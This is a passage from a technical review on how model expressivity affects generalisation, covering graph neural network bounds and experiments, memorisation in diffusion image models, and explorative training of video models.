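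*Rademacher Meets Colors* gives a similar bound that depends on the graphs in the sample. Suppose the test sorts m graphs into p groups that it can't divide further. For networks with outputs between −1 and 1, the Rademacher complexity is then at most

√(p/m)

The bound holds because the network must give all the graphs in a group the same output. When each graph gets a random label of +1 or −1, the labels within a group partly cancel, so a group of k graphs contributes at most about √k. For m graphs in p groups, the contributions total at most √(pm), and dividing by m gives the bound. With 1,000 graphs, the bound is 0.1 for ten groups and 1, the maximum, if every graph has its own group. A more expressive network divides the graphs at least as finely, so its bound is at least as large.

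The paper presents this as confirmation that greater expressivity worsens generalisation, but it only compares upper bounds on the error and leaves experiments to future work. A larger bound doesn't show that the actual error is larger. On common data sets, the bound also can't rank the models. ENZYMES, a collection of 600 proteins, contains 595 graphs that the ordinary test can tell apart, so the bound is already 0.996 for plain message passing, and a more expressive network can hardly raise it.

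Morris and colleagues did run experiments. They trained networks with between zero and six message-passing layers and compared the gap between training and test accuracy with the number of graphs that the test could tell apart. Going from zero to four layers had these effects:

| Data set | Graphs told apart | Accuracy gap in points | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 385 → 595 | 7.0 → 37.1 | 33.7% → 62.7% |
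| MUTAGENICITY | 2,819 → 4,317 | 1.5 → 16.4 | 75.7% → 82.7% |
| NCI1 | 2,889 → 4,039 | 6.5 → 16.6 | 67.9% → 83.2% |
| MCF-7 | 11,533 → 27,059 | −0.2 → −0.1 | 91.9% → 92.1% |

In the first three rows the gap grew, and Morris and colleagues conclude that the results largely confirm their theory. But test accuracy also rose, and the gap grew only because training accuracy rose even more. The deeper network is therefore the better choice for prediction, despite its larger gap.

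The number of distinguishable graphs also only partly explains the gap. On ENZYMES, one layer could tell apart 595 graphs and three more layers did not increase that number, yet the gap grew from 14.4 to 37.1 points. On MCF-7, the number more than doubled while the gap stayed near zero. Adding layers also adds parameters, which may affect the gap more.

Finer distinctions can even help a learner. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) points out that the network treats graphs with the same colours as copies of a single pattern. A training set with more colours therefore contains more distinct examples.

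### A task that depends on short cycles

In *Graph Representational Learning*, Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of expressivity on a task with a known answer. They generated 3,000 random graphs and counted the cycles of length three and four in each. They labelled a graph 1 if its count was above the median and 0 if it was below.

They then trained seven kinds of network. Three of them were message-passing networks that also received, for each vertex, the number of cycles of certain lengths that pass through it. The three most expressive kinds work with many modified copies of the graph or with pairs of vertices. All seven exceeded 99% accuracy on the training graphs. On one family of random graphs, in which every possible edge is equally likely, the test accuracies were:

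| Network, from least to most expressive | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 84.9% |
| With counts of 3-cycles | 86.6% |
| With counts of 3- and 4-cycles | 97.9% |
| With counts of cycles up to length 7 | 96.6% |
| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4% |
| Local Folklore 2-GNN | 84.5% |

The best network has exactly the information that determines the labels. The most expressive one does no better than plain message passing.

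The table is weaker evidence against expressivity than it first appears. The networks with cycle counts receive the relevant numbers as inputs, whereas the last three must compute them from the edges. The drop of about ten points between the fourth and fifth rows could therefore come from this difference in design. The third and fourth rows give a fairer comparison because the only change is the addition of irrelevant counts. Accuracy still fell there, but by only 1.3 points, as the error rate rose from 2.1% to 3.4%.

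Maskey and colleagues also repeated the random-label experiment on three molecule datasets, BZR, MUTAGENICITY and NCI109. They replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones and left the graphs unchanged. As with images, the training loss went to zero while the test error rose sharply.

### No more expressivity than the labels require

Maskey and colleagues explain these results with a bound that includes a distance between graphs. To compute it, one unfolds each graph into trees. The tree for a vertex contains its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, down to a fixed depth. The distance between two graphs is the smallest total change needed to turn one collection of trees into the other. If a network also receives cycle counts, one attaches them to the vertices before unfolding, so each kind of network has its own distance.

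The bound assumes that similar graphs usually have similar labels, or more exactly, that the probability of each label changes at a limited rate C as the distance grows. Leaving out constants, the margin and the confidence level, the expected error on the test graphs is at most

training error + M/N^(2α) + C·ξ

Here N is the number of training graphs, M measures the size of the network and its weights, and α can be any number below 1/4. The last term contains ξ, the largest distance from any test graph to its nearest training graph. More training graphs reduce the middle term, and training graphs that resemble the test graphs reduce the last one.

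Suppose that the labels depend only on the numbers of 3-cycles and 4-cycles. If a network that receives these counts cannot distinguish a test graph from a training graph, the distance between the graphs is zero and they have the same label. If the network also receives counts of 7-cycles, and the two graphs have different numbers of them, the distance is no longer zero, although the difference doesn't affect the label. Maskey and colleagues proved that ξ either stays the same or grows when a network receives extra counts. The middle term may grow too.

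A network with too few counts doesn't have this problem, but it may be unable to fit the training labels. Maskey and colleagues conclude that the best network is exactly as expressive as the labels require.

The theorem only gives an upper limit on the error for each kind of network, so it doesn't prove this. On real data sets these limits are of the order of 10,000, although an error rate can't exceed 1. An earlier bound of the same type was about 10¹⁶. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are only qualitative guidelines and that the relevant distance is often unknown. The limit for the more expressive network also doesn't account for the possibility that the network learns to disregard the irrelevant counts. In random-feature regression, a theorem shows that extra features never raise the expected error when the penalty is chosen optimally.

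Still, the experiments support the general idea. On MUTAGENICITY, NCI109 and BZR, accuracy was lower for test graphs that were further from the training set. Maskey and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Maya Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, in which models that ignored the edges, and so couldn't pick up accidental patterns in them, beat elaborate graph networks on some tasks.

### When more expressive graph networks do better

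Extra expressivity also often improves generalisation. Giorgos Bouritsas and colleagues found that predictions often improve when each vertex is given information about the small patterns around it. The ordinary Weisfeiler-Leman test already separates nearly all the graphs in widely used data sets, so the improvement can't come mainly from separating graphs that plain message passing confuses.

Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, explain the improvement by the distance between the classes. They describe each graph by a vector that counts its vertices of each colour, and separate the vectors with a linear classifier. If all the vectors fit in a ball of radius r and the classifier keeps a margin of λ on either side of its boundary, the relevant VC dimension is of order

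r²/λ²

however many colours there are. With r = 1, doubling the margin from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers this from about 100 to about 25. Extra expressivity adds coordinates to the vectors, but it can still improve the guarantee if it moves the two classes further apart.

In the simplest example, the ring and the two triangles have identical vectors with ordinary colours. If the starting colours depend on whether a vertex lies in a triangle, the two graphs have no colours in common. After scaling to length 1, their vectors are √2 apart, the largest distance possible for vectors of counts.

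But the same change can shrink the margin, as Franks and colleagues showed with constructed examples. Extra colours may separate graphs that have the same label, which spreads the classes out. Franks and colleagues proved that the margin grows if every pair of graphs with different labels gains more squared distance than any pair with the same label. This condition is consistent with Maskey and colleagues' conclusion that the extra distinctions should follow the labels.

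Franks and colleagues built a data set to show that telling graphs apart is not enough for generalisation. The ordinary test separates every pair of graphs in it after one round, but a message-passing network got only 48 to 49% of the test graphs right, no better than guessing. When the vertices carried information about one suitable pattern, accuracy rose to 100%. Without that information, the network can recognise each training graph, but nothing it recognises in them carries over to new graphs.

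Results on real data were mixed. Adding information about cycles of length three and four to the linear classifier raised its test accuracy on ENZYMES from 34.1% to 40.6%. On PROTEINS, another collection of proteins, the same change raised training accuracy from 79.9% to 90.5% but lowered test accuracy from 68.1% to 65.2%. The classical account predicts this result when a more expressive model fits accidental patterns.

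The margins account for only one of these results. On PROTEINS the average margin shrank from 0.090 to 0.056, as the theory suggests. On ENZYMES it also shrank, from 0.023 to 0.020, although test accuracy went up. Margins may therefore be useful for some data sets, but nobody can yet use them to predict reliably whether a more expressive graph network will do better.

### Image generators that would copy their training data

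A classifier with zero training error can still generalise well. But if a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates most AI images, fit its training objective perfectly, it could only reproduce its training examples.

To train a diffusion model, one adds random noise to images and has a network estimate the originals from the noisy versions. To generate an image, one starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove it gradually. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, analyse what happens if the network reaches the lowest possible training loss.

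Suppose a noisy image z is a training image scaled by a, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in each pixel. With squared error as the loss, the best estimate of the original is an average of all the training images,

Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − axᵢ‖²/(2s²))

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The weight wᵢ is the probability that z came from the training image xᵢ. At high noise levels many images have similar weights. As the noise decreases, the image that z most resembles gets a larger weight, which pulls z closer to it and makes its weight larger still. In the end one weight is almost 1, and the process produces that training image.

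A model that generates new images must therefore miss the minimum of its training loss. This can happen because the network can't represent the exact minimiser or because training doesn't reach it.

### New images from local patches

Kamb and Ganguli studied two restrictions that convolutional networks impose. Under locality, the output at a pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around it. Under translation symmetry, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. They worked out the function with the lowest loss under each restriction.

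With translation symmetry alone, the model can only produce shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, the model weights the training images separately for each pixel, based on how well the patch around that pixel matches the patch at the same position in each training image. Distant parts of the picture can then match different training images. With both restrictions, a patch can also come from anywhere in a training image, so the model produces a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

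Their smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The unrestricted minimiser can produce only these two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the only rule is that each pixel in a finished image must have the majority colour of its patch. In an image with 32 columns, for example, the columns can form 16 neighbouring pairs, each all black or all white. Each patch then contains at least six pixels of the same colour as its centre, so the rule holds. These vertical stripes alone give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different images.

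Kamb and Ganguli compared their formulas with convolutional networks trained on digits, clothing, faces and CIFAR-10 photographs. When a formula and a network started from the same noise, the formula typically predicted about 90% or more of the variation in the network's pixels. However, they had to take the patch size at each noise level from the trained networks.

Many practical models also contain attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. The local formula still predicted about 77% of the variation for one such network, compared with 48% for the unrestricted minimiser. The theory doesn't explain why these models often turned the patch mosaic into a recognisable object.

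Limiting expressivity prevents copying here but doesn't guarantee good images. Late in the process, the patches in these networks are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can't influence how many legs appear in another. The networks trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs, and the formula reproduced these mistakes. More expressive networks can avoid such errors, but they could also come closer to memorising.

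*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the explanation to diffusion models that work with discrete symbols instead of continuous pixel values. Locality and symmetry were insufficient for masked diffusion, so the paper adds constraints from the architecture and the training process, but it describes this part of the theory as heuristic.

### Stopping before memorisation

Limiting training time can also prevent copying. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

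The networks began to produce good images after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training photographs. Memorisation started later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph, which is about 307,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and about 2.5 million for 8,192. The model generates good new images between these two times, and more data make this period longer. By the same figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 photographs would start memorising before its images became good.

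When Bonnaire and colleagues used all the photographs in every training step, memorisation still started at a time proportional to the size of the training set. This rules out the explanation that larger training sets delay memorisation only because the network trains on each photograph less often.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the order in which networks learn. The exact minimiser combines a smooth part, which is close to the right answer for the whole population of faces, with sharp variations around the individual training images. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first. The researchers also derived the same two timescales mathematically for a simpler random-features model.

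Extra expressivity can make generalisation worse if training isn't shortened to match. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks of three widths, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Doubling the width halved both the time to good images and the time to memorisation. These rules imply that after 200,000 steps on 1,024 photographs, the 4-million-parameter network would still generate new faces, while the 16-million-parameter network would already have begun to copy. The larger network would also generate new faces if it were stopped at 100,000 steps. The smallest training set that left a useful period between the two times was about the same for all three widths.

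With enough data, a network of fixed size can no longer represent the exact minimiser of the training loss, and this limited expressivity keeps it from memorising the data however long it trains. Networks can also generalise with less data, when they are still expressive enough to memorise it.

Bonnaire and colleagues argue that the architecture can't be the main explanation, since networks with all the usual restrictions still memorise small training sets. This is compatible with Kamb and Ganguli's results. In one architecture they tested, the U-Net, the output at a pixel can in principle depend on the whole image. Locality in such a network may be a tendency that long training on few images can overcome.

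### More generative expressivity and less overfitting in video models

A recent result on video seems to show the opposite, although it uses "expressivity" in another sense. *Explorative Modeling* (Gladstone, Ji and Du, 2026) defines generative expressivity as the number of distinct kinds of output a training objective lets a model capture. Suppose the right answer to some input is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. A model trained to give a single answer that minimises squared error will answer 0, which is never right, however many parameters the model has.

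To fix this, Gladstone and colleagues have the model generate several candidates from different random inputs, and apply the training loss only to the candidate closest to the real example. With two candidates, one can settle on −1 and the other on +1. They added this procedure to existing generative models, including ones that produce video in four denoising steps.

The video models were trained on a fairly small collection of short clips until performance on held-out clips got worse. Models that explored more candidates overfitted less. The best score was 37.5 without exploration and 30.0 with it, on a measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones (lower is better).

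Gladstone and colleagues suggest that a model with too little generative expressivity fits blurred averages that don't appear in the real data, and that extra candidates may also make simple solutions easier to find. They didn't test these explanations separately. Each extra candidate also requires more computation, so part of the improvement could have come from other effects of the change in training.

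Exploring more candidates changes the training objective but not the functions the network can compute, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence from graph networks or image generators. It does show that a model can overfit more when its objective prevents it from representing the variety in the data.
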